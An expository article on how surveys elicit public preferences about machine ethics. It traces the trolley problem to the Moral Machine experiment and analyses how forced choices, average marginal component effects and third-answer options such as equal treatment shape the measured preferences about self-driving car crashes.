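# Eliciting Human Preferences About Machine Ethics: Forced-Choice Dilemmas and Other Formats

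## What these surveys measure and the formats they use

Machine ethics is the study of how automated systems ought to act, and part of it relies on surveys. Researchers describe a situation in which a machine, usually a self-driving car, will harm somebody whatever it does, and ask members of the public what it should do. In a typical case, the car's brakes have failed and it will hit a woman unless it swerves into a man.

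An elicitation format is how a researcher asks a question and what kinds of answer it allows. A researcher can ask about this crash in many formats. Here are six, with illustrative wordings.

| Format | Question | What one person's answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Should the car stay on course and kill the woman, or swerve and kill the man? | One of two options |
| Choice with a third answer | The same two options, plus "the car should ignore whether the victim is a man or a woman" | One of three options |
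| Acceptability rating | How acceptable would it be for the car to swerve and kill the man, from 0 to 100? | A number for one action |
| Ranking | Order these from best to worst: always spare the woman; always spare the man; always stay on course; pick at random | An order, without distances |
| Allotment of points | Divide 100 points among the same four instructions, giving more to those you find more moral | An order, with distances |
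| Open answer | What should the car do, and why? | Free text |

A forced choice offers two options and no way to decline, call a tie or propose something else. Anyone can answer in seconds, and the answers are easy to count. The Moral Machine is the best-known survey that uses this format.

The third answer comes in several versions with different meanings. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) let people say that cars should treat both lives equally, and most did. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) offered "no preference". *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) named a procedure, such as having cars alternate between the two kinds of victim. Someone with no view about the man and the woman could tick "no preference", but that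 label would misdescribe someone who firmly objects to a car that takes sex into account, since that objection is itself a strong preference.

Ratings, sliders and point allocations all yield graded judgements, meaning answers by degree. In one survey from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), people placed the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). In another, they split 100 points between different algorithms. In the dilemma about the man and the woman, a person who finds both killings abhorrent can rate each at 5. If asked to split 100 points, the same person has to allocate them all, and a 50–50 split looks the same whether they find both options tolerable or both dreadful. An open answer lets people say which they mean, but somebody then has to sort the text into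 categories.

### From the runaway tram to the self-driving car

The man-or-woman case descends from the trolley problem, a puzzle in moral philosophy. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people are appalled by the idea of framing him, even though this would also trade one life for five.

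Foot used the two cases to test the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to intend that harm. She explained the cases differently, arguing that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody either way and should injure as few people as possible, while the judge would injure one man to help others.

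*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) added the failed brakes and a harder case, in which the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley towards one workman and away from five. If the bystander does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five people die. Foot's distinction would therefore seem to forbid him to throw the switch, but Thomson thought he may. She gave the name "the trolley problem" to the question of why he may do this when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs. In a further variant, the only way to stop the train is to push a man off a footbridge into its path, which most people think is wrong (New Statesman, 2025).

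Thomson asked whether turning the trolley is *permissible*. Everybody she asked about the driver said yes, but some thought that morality requires him to turn it, while others disagreed and felt some discomfort at the idea. A forced choice between turning and not turning could easily have recorded the same answer for all of them. She also noted in a footnote that the philosopher John Taurek might tell the driver to flip a coin, which is neither of those two options.

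A scenario in which some people must die so that others live is called a sacrificial dilemma. According to Paulo and colleagues, research on these dilemmas was seen as too hypothetical until self-driving cars gave it a possible application. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that the usual argument for applying the dilemmas to cars is that a human driver acts on instinct in a crash, whereas a car that processes information faster may have to follow a decision somebody made beforehand. Bonnefon and colleagues argued that with millions of cars on the road, even improbable crashes will happen, and that programmers would need rules for such crashes even if none ever happened.

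That last step is open to dispute. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite the view that training a car is more like conditioning an animal than writing out instructions. If so, it is unclear how much effort should go into enforcing one behaviour in very rare crashes.

The car's behaviour, however engineers produce it, amounts to a decision rule that specifies what to do in every case the car may meet. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, write this rule as a function *F*: *X* → *Y*, where *X* is the set of situations and *Y* is the set of possible outputs. For each situation *x*, the rule must pick one of the outputs available there, *Y*(*x*). In the example, *x* is the crash and *Y*(*x*) has two members, hitting the woman and hitting the man. An answer to the survey question gives direct evidence about *F* only at that *x*, and not about a crash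 with two women, or with a man and a child. Some principles that sound like complete rules also leave cases undecided. "Save as many lives as possible" doesn't determine whether to hit the man or the woman, because one person dies either way, as Paulo and colleagues point out about a similar case.

Flanigan and Si also list studies on topics other than cars, which try to learn people's preferences about who should receive a donated kidney, how to allocate food to food banks, and how large language models (the systems behind chatbots) should respond to prompts.

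### Stated and considered preferences

An answer about an imaginary crash is a stated preference, which is expressed about a hypothetical case rather than shown in real behaviour. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that nobody could yet record actual consumer choices. Anyone who wanted to settle the ethics of self-driving cars before they reached the market had to rely on hypothetical choices. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, argue more generally for predicting a technology's social and behavioural effects before it exists, while people can still guide its development.

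A considered preference is what a person still endorses after seeing the alternatives, the reasons and the consequences. Suppose a respondent picks "hit the man" in two seconds, then takes her answer back when she learns that every car of that make will do the same in every such crash, and that the car could have ignored the victims' sex. Her first reply answered the question on the screen but was a poor indication of what she wants from cars.

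Bigman and Gray argue that if researchers forced people to choose between black and white victims, the totals could reveal a racial bias without showing that people want to share the road with cars that act on that bias.

All this assumes that people already have considered preferences. Awad and colleagues leave open whether two formats that give different results are measuring one stable set of preferences in different ways or bringing out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If the preferences are fragmented, reflection helps form them, so a survey taken before that reflection could not have measured the result.

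### Judging, accepting and legislating

Researchers may also ask about the same crash to measure different things. They may want to measure moral judgement (is it wrong for the car to swerve into the man?), acceptance (would you ride in a car that does this, or put up with one on your street?) or policy preference (should the law require it?). A person can, without contradiction, think the swerve permissible, refuse to buy the car and oppose any law on the subject.

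Bonnefon and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in six online surveys of US residents in 2015. Their cases set a car's passengers against pedestrians. In one survey, 376 people considered a sacrifice, made by either a human driver or an algorithm, that would save one or ten pedestrians. They gave the sacrifice a median morality rating of 70. Their average agreement that the law should enforce it was below the midpoint of a 0–100 scale in every version. Agreement was highest for algorithms that saved ten people, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 46.

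Questions about buying a car produced a similar pattern. In another survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with a companion, in some versions a family member. Even when the companion was a relative, they rated the morality of sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers. Regulation also lowered willingness to buy. Among 393 people in a later survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one under a government rule to minimise casualties.

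The participants were paid online workers, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that they had surveyed public opinion when the issue was very new, so the size of these gaps may not last. The gaps themselves are harder to dismiss, because the same people gave the diverging answers within a single survey. It is less clear how far this applies to the case of the man and the woman. Respondents' own safety is not at stake there, which removes one obvious reason to admire a car but refuse to buy it.

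Survey wording often leaves unclear what respondents are supposed to judge. One respondent may read "What should the car do?" as a request for a moral verdict, and another may read it as a vote on regulation. Paulo and colleagues were more explicit, telling participants that their task was to decide how to program self-driving cars.

### Four tests of a format

Some philosophers deny that public preferences should settle policy on machine ethics at all. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite the view that lay opinion should count only alongside expert insight and after screening for bias and coherence. Measurement matters even on that view, because screening is of little use if the survey format has already distorted the answers. According to Baum (2020), anyone who wants an AI to follow society's ethical views must decide whose views to include, how to measure them, and how to combine them.

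A format should let people say what they think. Flanigan and Si give the example of a trolley that will hit either a thousand strangers or the respondent's mother. Someone who cares deeply about both the number of people saved and her family may have no answer she would stand behind, but a forced choice records one anyway. In the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, which offered a "no preference" option, participants chose it in 18.9% of 3,158 answers. This shows that people want the option but not why, because they may choose it out of indifference, inner conflict or fatigue.

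Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when a researcher repeats a question. If a respondent spares the woman on Monday and the man on Friday, either answer alone is weak evidence of what the respondent wants. Flanigan and Si suggest that one cause of unstable answers is that people who feel torn may respond arbitrarily when they have to pick. High stability proves less than low stability does, because a respondent who always clicks the left-hand button is also perfectly stable.

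Answers should also stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Awad and colleagues noted that Bigman and Gray's first two options contained the word "kill" and the third, equal treatment, did not, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had also run a second study with more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues calculated that, on half of the questions, the share choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Wording may not account for the whole drop, because the first study sampled people in the US and the UK, while the second used a different online panel in the US only.

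The hardest thing to test is whether answers predict what people endorse on reflection. Bigman and Gray concluded that totals of forced choices "may not accurately reveal" how people want cars to act. The "may" is appropriate because their example about race was a thought experiment. A direct test would ask people the question, explain the alternatives and consequences, let them argue, and then ask them again. But if the second round only lets them choose between the man and the woman, anyone who has since decided that the car should ignore sex still can't say so.

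## How forced choices are turned into preferences: the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities launched it in June 2016, in English and later in nine other languages. Over the next eighteen months, people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions on it. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reduced those decisions to nine numbers, one for each crash feature they varied, and offered these numbers as a starting point for public debate about machine ethics.

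### Who took part

Awad and colleagues hoped the site would go viral, and they did not draw a sample. After each session, the site showed visitors a summary of their choices that they could share online. About 2.3 million people took part. About 586,000 of them gave demographic details, and only 27% of that group were female. Most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

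To see how much this mattered, the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education. Every effect kept its direction and rank except the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The researchers admit that this reweighting relies on a strong assumption, for instance that the women who visited the site resemble the women who didn't. They also argue that their visitors probably resemble the first people who will buy self-driving cars, but they advise policymakers not to treat the results as definitive.

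### How the website builds a dilemma

A session consists of 13 dilemmas. In each, the visitor sees two pictures and the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one picture the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills the other group. The deaths are certain in both. The visitor clicks on the preferred outcome and can avoid choosing only by leaving the site. The program fills each group with one to five members from a set of 20 characters, including a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

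Twelve of the 13 dilemmas test the victims' species, number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each feature. To build a dilemma about sex, the program draws a group size, say two. It then draws two female characters, perhaps a girl and a female doctor, and matches them with their male counterparts, a boy and a male doctor. The female characters go on one side of the dilemma and the male characters on the other.

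The program then sets three more features at random: which group will die if the car stays on course, whether both groups are pedestrians or one is inside the car, and whether there are traffic signals and who is obeying them. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, there are 791 possible line-ups for dilemmas that compare the sexes, and the three extra features give 18 versions of each. Including dilemmas about the other five compared features, the total is about 26 million. The thirteenth dilemma of a session does not follow this scheme and has random characters on both sides.

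For dilemmas about number, the program instead creates two identical groups and adds extra characters to one, so the larger group always contains a match for every character in the smaller one.

There are so many dilemmas that hardly anyone sees the same one twice, so the site can't show whether people would repeat their answers. The method for generating dilemmas also never sets men against men or women against women. The researchers later added a few such dilemmas but left them out of the main results.

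### Conjoint analysis and the AMCE

Conjoint analysis varies several features of the options at once and estimates from people's choices how much each feature matters. Researchers can ask respondents to choose between the options or to rate them, but *Changing the lens* (Treger, 2025) notes that many political science studies use or report only the forced choices.

The quantity that Awad and colleagues estimated is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in the chance of being chosen when one feature changes and the others vary at random. On the Moral Machine, to be chosen is to be spared, so for sex the formula is

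AMCE = P(spared, if the group is female) − P(spared, if the group is male)

To measure the preference for saving women over men, the researchers take all the dilemmas that set women against men and subtract the share in which the men survive from the share in which the women survive. Random assignment makes this comparison fair. Women are no more likely than men to be crossing on a green light, for example, so the lights cannot explain why people save women more often. A few comparisons need extra care. For example, crossing signals don't apply to passengers, so the researchers compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without signals.

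In each dilemma, one group survives and the other dies, so the two groups' survival shares add up to one. If women survive in a share *p* of the dilemmas, men survive in 1 − *p*, and the AMCE is 2*p* − 1. An AMCE of 0.12 means that women survived in about 56% of the dilemmas and men in about 44%.

### The nine effects

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives numerical values for all nine effects. The last column below converts each into an approximate survival rate using the formula 2*p* − 1.

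| Respondents tended to spare | AMCE | How often that side survived |
|---|---|---|
| Humans rather than pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters rather than fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| The young rather than the elderly | 0.49 | 75% |
| People crossing legally rather than illegally | 0.35 | 68% |
| People of higher rather than lower status | 0.35 | 68% |
| The fit rather than the less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women rather than men | 0.12 | 56% |
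| Pedestrians rather than passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues suggested that the three largest effects could serve as building blocks for discussions of machine ethics. In their accepted manuscript, they said they thought the two smallest were too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates. They also compared the results with the rules that a German government commission on automated driving issued in 2017, one of which forbids distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. They predicted a strong backlash on the day a car sacrifices children, though they did not say that governments must follow public opinion. Their prediction assumes that the effect of 0.49 for age measures what people want from cars.

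Almost half a million respondents answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and no effect changed direction between groups defined by any of these characteristics. For example, both male and female respondents spared women more often than men, but the tendency was stronger among female respondents.

Answers varied more between countries. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their answers were. The preference for the young was weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preferences for women and for fit people were unusually strong in a "Southern" cluster of Latin American countries and places with French influence. Countries that were culturally more distant from the United States also tended to give answers that differed more from American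 ones, with a correlation of 0.49. The researchers took this as a sign that the data are reliable despite the self-selected sample.

The size of an effect also depends on which groups the program pairs. In a dilemma with women on both sides, one group of women survives and the other dies, whatever the respondent prefers. If such pairs made up half of the dilemmas about sex, groups of women would survive 53% of the time instead of 56%, and the AMCE would drop from 0.12 to 0.06. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues expected like-against-like pairs to halve the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status, and to leave the effect of number unchanged. Species would then fall to 0.29 and age to about 0.25, behind both number and obeying the signals. The researchers left these pairs out because they would make the comparison unfair. That is reasonable, but the order in the table depends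 partly on this decision, so the table isn't a general ranking of how much people care about each feature.

### What the design does well

People can agree both that cars should spare children and that they should spare those who obey the signals. Survey questions about one principle at a time don't show what respondents would want when a child runs across on red and the car can avoid her only by hitting an elderly man who is crossing on green. On the Moral Machine, respondents have to choose which principle takes priority. Awad and colleagues stressed this advantage in their 2020 reply to Bigman and Gray, who had asked about each feature separately.

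The site could also test nine features, far more than an ordinary survey can, because it had millions of respondents and the sample researchers need grows exponentially with the number of features. The AMCE also requires no theory of how people combine the features. The calculation works whether visitors weighed all nine or followed a simple rule, such as always letting the car drive on.

Respondents also don't have to interpret abstract policy language. They look at who dies in each picture and click. This avoids part of the difficulty Bigman and Gray had in putting equal treatment into words, where a small change in wording may have shifted the answers. Pictures can be unclear too, but visitors could open a written description of each outcome. The effects were larger among those who did, so unclear pictures probably made the published effects too small. Awad and colleagues also found similar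 effects whether a dilemma came first or last in a session, and whether an outcome appeared on the left or the right.

### What the models assume about people with no preference

Another common way to turn paired choices into preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score, *u*, and assumes that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

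P(A over B) = exp(uA) / (exp(uA) + exp(uB))

The further A's score is above B's, the closer this probability is to 1. If women survive in 60% of the dilemmas, women's score is higher than men's by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. An analyst can also calculate each score from weights for attributes such as age, sex and number, and then predict the choice in a dilemma that nobody has answered. Awad and colleagues used AMCEs for their main results, but some voting systems based on the same data use related models.

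The Bradley-Terry model can represent a person who has no preference between A and B only by giving the two options equal scores, which means she chooses each with probability one half. The scores are therefore the same for someone who firmly believes that a car must never consider sex, someone who has never thought about it, and someone who is painfully torn between the two deaths.

The AMCE involves no such theory of choice, but it does require an answer to every dilemma. In the supplement by Awad and colleagues, each side of a dilemma gets a 1 if the respondent spares it and a 0 if not, and the two values must add up to 1. Respondents cannot enter a tie, which would give each side a half. Suppose a woman thinks that sex should not matter. She may click at random, always click on the left-hand picture, or always keep the car on course. Because the program shuffles the sides and the courses,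 each of these habits will lead her to save women and men equally often over many dilemmas. Her answers then pull the average effect of sex towards zero, but the data do not record that she thinks sex should be ignored.

### Two populations with the same result

Suppose 80% of people in a population want the car to ignore sex and choose at random when it must save either women or men. The other 20% always save women. Women survive in half of the first group's dilemmas and all of the second group's, so their overall survival rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60%. Men survive in the remaining 40%, so the AMCE is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

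A second population could produce the same results even if nobody in it wanted the car to ignore sex. Suppose 60% of people always prefer to save women and 40% always prefer to save men, and they all choose accordingly. Women again survive in 60% of the dilemmas, so the AMCE is again 0.20, and the Bradley-Terry scores are also identical. Yet four in five people in the first population would object to a car that takes sex into account, while everyone in the second wants such a car and they disagree only about whom it should favour. It is impossible to distinguish the two populations using these totals, and a larger sample would only measure the same 0.20 more precisely.

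One might hope to separate them by looking at individuals, since each full session contains two dilemmas about sex. The expected patterns do differ:

| Population | AMCE | Saves women twice | Saves men twice | Saves one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% choose at random, 20% always save women | 0.20 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 60% always save women, 40% always save men | 0.20 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

With real respondents the contrast would be much less clear. The two dilemmas also differ in who is obeying the signals, who is inside the car and what happens if it stays on course. Somebody who prefers to save women, but cares more about the signals, may well save the women in one dilemma and the men in the other. Such mixed answers show that sex didn't decide both choices, but not that the respondent wants the car to ignore sex. A single session is also weak evidence of any one person's preferences,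 because somebody who tosses a coin will save the same sex twice in half of all sessions.

An AMCE can even have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that this can happen even when every respondent chooses rationally. Suppose 40% of people always save women, while 60% slightly prefer to save men but save whichever group is crossing legally if only one is. Only one group is crossing legally in half of the dilemmas, and it is the women as often as the men. Women survive 70% of the time in these dilemmas, because the 40% always save them and the 60% save them half the time. In the other dilemmas, women survive 40% of the time. Overall, women survive 55% of the time and men 45%, which gives an AMCE of 0.10 in favour of women, although most people prefer to save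 men.

The 0.10 correctly describes how much being female improves a group's chances in this set of dilemmas. But it would be a mistake to read an average effect on choices as the share of people who want something. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, points out that uncovering preferences is only one of two distinct purposes such experiments can serve.

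### Could respondents simply ignore a feature?

In their 2020 reply, Awad and colleagues conceded that respondents could not say outright that a feature should not count, but argued that people could still act on that view. Every dilemma involves at least two features, so someone who wanted the car to ignore age could ignore it when choosing. The researchers wrote that if millions of people had done this, the preference about age would have disappeared and age would have ranked last of the nine features.

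The two imaginary populations help to test this defence. Let *a* be the share of people who always save women and *b* the share who always save men, while everybody else ignores sex. People who ignore sex add nothing to the difference, so the AMCE is *a* − *b*. If 99% of people ignore sex and 1% always save women, the AMCE is 0.01, and the defence works. If 80% ignore sex and 20% always save women, the AMCE is 0.20, which is larger than the effect the Moral Machine recorded for sex. A feature can therefore have a substantial weight even if millions of people ignore it, as the defence supposes.

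The same reasoning limits how many people could have been ignoring each feature. If every respondent either ignores a feature or acts on it consistently, an AMCE of 0.12 for sex means that at most 88% of respondents ignored it. The maximum is then 51% for age, 49% for number and 42% for species. A narrow majority could therefore have wanted age left out, even though it is one of the three "strong" preferences, but a majority could not have ignored number or species. The true shares could be far lower than these maximums. Still, Bigman and Gray's finding that most people choose equal treatment when they can need not contradict the Moral Machine's totals.

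An AMCE near zero would not have shown that people wanted the car to ignore an attribute, either. If half of a population always saved women and the other half always saved men, the AMCE for sex would be zero even though everyone wanted the car to take sex into account.

The defence also relies on respondents to do something difficult. The two groups in a dilemma about sex match person for person except in sex, so someone who wants to ignore sex has to decide by the crossing signals, by who is in the car, or by whether the car has to swerve. If she thinks none of these should count either, she can only click at random. Some people may also act on a bias they would reject if they noticed it. Awad and colleagues suspected this for social status, because users who later set their priorities on sliders tended to favour treating people of different status equally.

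These ambiguities affect any study that treats the AMCEs as a record of human values. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far each language model's nine AMCEs are from the human ones, and counts a smaller distance as better alignment. A model that ignored sex would have an AMCE of zero for sex and would be rated less aligned because of it, even in the first imaginary population, where 80% of people want sex to be ignored.

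Scores for single countries need similar care. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes its benchmarks from the Moral Machine's public results, which rescale each effect so that the weakest of 117 countries gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. For sparing more people, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States scores 0.68. Japan's preference for saving more people was therefore the weakest of the 117, but its score of zero doesn't mean that Japanese respondents didn't care how many died.

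Letting people abstain would distinguish the two imaginary populations. In the first, up to 80% might abstain and the rest would all save women, while in the second nobody would have a reason to abstain. *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments* (Miller and Ziegler, 2024) shows in theory that an option to abstain can change both the size and the sign of an AMCE. To compare the two formats directly, Miller and Ziegler (2022) designed an experiment in which respondents were randomly assigned either to choose one of two news stories or to have the option of choosing neither. On the Moral Machine, however, an abstention could mean either that the person wants the car to ignore sex or that they just don't want to answer.

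## Adding a third answer: equal treatment, chance or staying on course

An abstention is ambiguous, but researchers can offer the missing answer as an explicit option. Bigman and Gray did this in April 2019 with samples from the United States and the United Kingdom that roughly matched each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. They excluded 647 people who had failed attention checks, which left 2,352.

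Each person randomly received one of two versions of the survey. In one version, 1,129 people answered forced choices, such as whether self-driving cars should kill men and save women or kill women and save men. In the other, 1,223 people could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally. Both versions had eight questions, one for each Moral Machine feature except species.

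When people had to choose between the sexes, 87.7% saved women. When they could ask for equal treatment, 97.9% did.

Because participants were assigned to a version at random, the two groups should have held similar views. Only 2.1% of the second group wanted cars to favour either sex. So, allowing for sampling error, at least about 86% of people would save women if they had to pick a victim, but would prefer cars to treat the sexes equally.

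When the survey left out the answer these people wanted, they did not choose at random, or they would have saved women only about half the time. Unlike the imaginary coin-tossers in the previous section, real respondents seem to have a second choice, and most seem to share the same one.

This weakens the earlier claim that at most 51% of Moral Machine respondents could have wanted cars to ignore age. If people who want this still save the young when forced to choose, the true share could be well above 51%.

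### One feature at a time

On the Moral Machine, women survived 56% of the time, far below Bigman and Gray's 87.7%. The table below gives the same comparison for age and number. Paulo and colleagues took the figures from Bigman and Gray's supplement for a 2024 chapter of their own.

| Side favoured | Chose to save that side in a forced question about one feature | How often that side survived on the Moral Machine |
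|---|---|---|
| Women rather than men | 87.7% | 56% |
| The young rather than the elderly | 96.1% | 75% |
| More people rather than fewer | 99.6% | 76% |

Bigman and Gray wrote that their forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, and took this as a sign that their simpler method worked. For these three features, people favour the same side in both surveys and the order of the features is the same, but the sizes of the preferences differ greatly.

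When a question asks about only one feature, respondents have nothing else to consider. Someone who leans very slightly towards women will answer "save women", and so will someone who would put women first in any crash. The percentage shows how many people lean each way, but not how strongly. On the Moral Machine, concerns about the crossing signals, the passengers or the swerve will often outweigh a slight leaning towards women.

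If 87.7% of people always saved women and 12.3% always saved men, the AMCE for sex would be 0.877 − 0.123, or about 0.75. The Moral Machine's figure was 0.12. The two results would be consistent if people decided about 16% of the dilemmas on the basis of sex and the rest on unrelated considerations, because 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12. For age and number, the same calculation gives a little over half. These shares are only illustrative, since the two surveys also differed in their samples, their use of pictures or words, and whether the question concerned a single crash or a general policy.

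The forced answers also support Awad and colleagues' point about priorities. Nearly everybody saves the young over the old and the larger group over the smaller one, but these answers don't show whom people would save if the larger group were elderly.

A third answer works better in questions about a single feature. If a respondent says that cars should treat men and women equally, the feature to ignore is clearly sex. In a Moral Machine dilemma, a respondent who chose a button marked "treat both groups equally" might want the car to ignore sex, the crossing signals, or everything in the picture.

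### What survives the objection about wording

Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions in Bigman and Gray's first study. The exception was the question about the number of people, where 60% still wanted cars to save more people and 39.7% chose equal treatment. Awad and colleagues objected that equal treatment was the only answer that did not mention killing. Paulo and colleagues add in their 2024 chapter that some people may have assumed nobody would die if they chose it. That would help explain the 39.7%, because an outcome with no deaths is better than one that saves only the larger group.

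In Bigman and Gray's second study, which used the more neutral wording with 843 people, support for equal treatment fell from 39.7% to 17.9% on the question about the number of people and from 77.3% to 61.1% on the question about age. These are two of the four questions on which Awad and colleagues counted a drop of 16 to 27 percentage points. On a third question, about people who obey or break the law, equal treatment was no longer the most common answer, and 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding.

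The objection weakens the result for sex much less. With the new wording, support for ignoring sex fell by only five points, to 92.6%, while 88.8% wanted cars to ignore physical fitness and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status. Awad and colleagues suggested saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill" both groups, which might lower these figures further. However, "indiscriminately" suggests recklessness, so their wording would be loaded in the other direction. Support for equal treatment would also have to fall by more than 30 points on each of the three features to lose its majority.

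Awad and colleagues also warned that people may pick the answer that sounds most respectable, though they acknowledged that other methods share this problem. Rewording does little to prevent this, because people can still recognise the third answer as the one that doesn't discriminate. The second study also had no forced-choice version, so only the first compares the two formats in randomly assigned groups.

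A large majority still wants the car to ignore sex, fitness and status. The case for ignoring age is weaker. But once the third answer makes clear that somebody will die, most people want the car to take number and obedience to the law into account.

### Impartiality and the rule that completes it

A car told to "treat men and women equally" needs a further instruction if it is heading towards a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Paulo and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier surveys did not distinguish between what the car should ignore when deciding and what it should then do.

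They call the first of these impartiality, following the philosopher Bernard Gert, who defined a choice as impartial if a certain sort of consideration has no influence on it. This definition only rules out a reason, in this case the victims' sex, and doesn't determine who will be hit.

The notation for decision rules makes this easy to see. Suppose that the outputs of the rule *F* are manoeuvres, such as staying on course or swerving. *F* is impartial about sex if

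*F*(*x*) = *F*(*x*′) whenever the situations *x* and *x*′ differ only in the victims' sex.

Always staying on course and always swerving both satisfy this condition, as does tossing a coin if the output can be a probability of swerving. All three rules are impartial, but who dies depends on which one is used.

They also differ in how equally they treat the victims. If the car always stays on course, the woman in its path will certainly die and the man will certainly live. Paulo and colleagues consider this impartial, because the car would have hit a man in the same position, but the two people have neither equal outcomes nor equal chances of surviving. A coin toss gives them the same chance. It would also give a group of three the same chance as one person standing alone, so two people would die on average, when the car could have limited the deaths to one.

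Sometimes a single rule isn't enough. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car about to hit a mother and her child. Staying on course kills both, swerving left kills only the child, and swerving right kills only the mother. The rule of saving as many lives as possible requires the car to swerve but doesn't settle the direction, while a random choice among all three options may kill both people needlessly. The two rules work better together, with the car first ruling out staying on course and then choosing left or right at random.

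Under a looser idea of impartiality, the car may consider morally relevant differences between people. Somebody might then call it impartial to save a doctor rather than a criminal, on the grounds that doctors do more for society. Paulo and colleagues set this version aside because people would first have to agree on which differences are relevant.

### Which rules people accept

Paulo and colleagues surveyed 102 people online in November 2023 to find out whether the rule matters to the public. The dilemmas set a child against an elderly person, a doctor against a homeless person, and a man against a woman. Each dilemma came in three versions, and everybody answered all nine. Every version let respondents choose which person to run over or pick a third answer, which was a different impartial rule in each version: inaction, random choice or alternating between the two kinds of victim.

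People chose the third answer 68% of the time. They chose it significantly more often when it was inaction (76%) than when it was random choice (67%) or alternation (61%). Paulo and colleagues think inaction appeals to people because it involves no deliberate decision to kill someone. People's choices varied even more by dilemma than by rule. They chose an impartial answer 90% of the time for sex and 74% for social status, but only 41% for age.

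The study compared each impartial rule only with choosing a victim by type, so it doesn't show how people would choose between inaction and a coin toss. People may also reject a rule without rejecting impartiality, so a third answer can still leave them without an acceptable choice if it ties impartiality to a rule they dislike. Someone who wants the car to ignore status but finds a lottery over lives repugnant has no good answer in the random version. She may choose to run over the doctor or the homeless person, and her answer will then count as wanting the car to consider status.

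The alternation answer had another problem in the dilemma about status, where the car would alternate between running over the doctor and running over the homeless person. A car could do this only if it could distinguish doctors from homeless people and had a record of which of them a car had hit last time. Status would then influence every decision, which impartiality in Gert's sense rules out. Alternating between staying on course and swerving, which Paulo and colleagues also mention, would not require such information. The 61% is therefore weak evidence about how people see impartial alternation.

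Some later researchers have combined equal treatment and chance in one answer. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of how people reason alongside an AI teammate, used a dilemma about protecting passengers or pedestrians. Its third option was to treat all lives equally, which the study equated with randomisation, so nobody could choose it to mean that the car should ignore who was at risk and stay on course. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) distinguishes chance from staying on course more clearly. It sets one passenger against ten pedestrians and offers "Random" alongside "Swerve" and "Stay", explicitly to avoid an artificial choice between two answers. Other third and fourth answers change the available outcomes, such as the compromise in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026).

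### How support for ignoring age falls

Age is the clearest example of how much the third answer's wording can matter, because a majority favored ignoring age in one survey but only a minority did in another.

| What the third answer told cars to do | Respondents | Chose it for age | Chose it for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups' lives equally | 1,223 in the US and UK | 77.3% | 97.9% |
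| Decide without considering personal features | 843 in the US | 61.1% | 92.6% |
| Follow a named rule (inaction, random choice or alternation) | 102 online | 41.2% | 89.5% |

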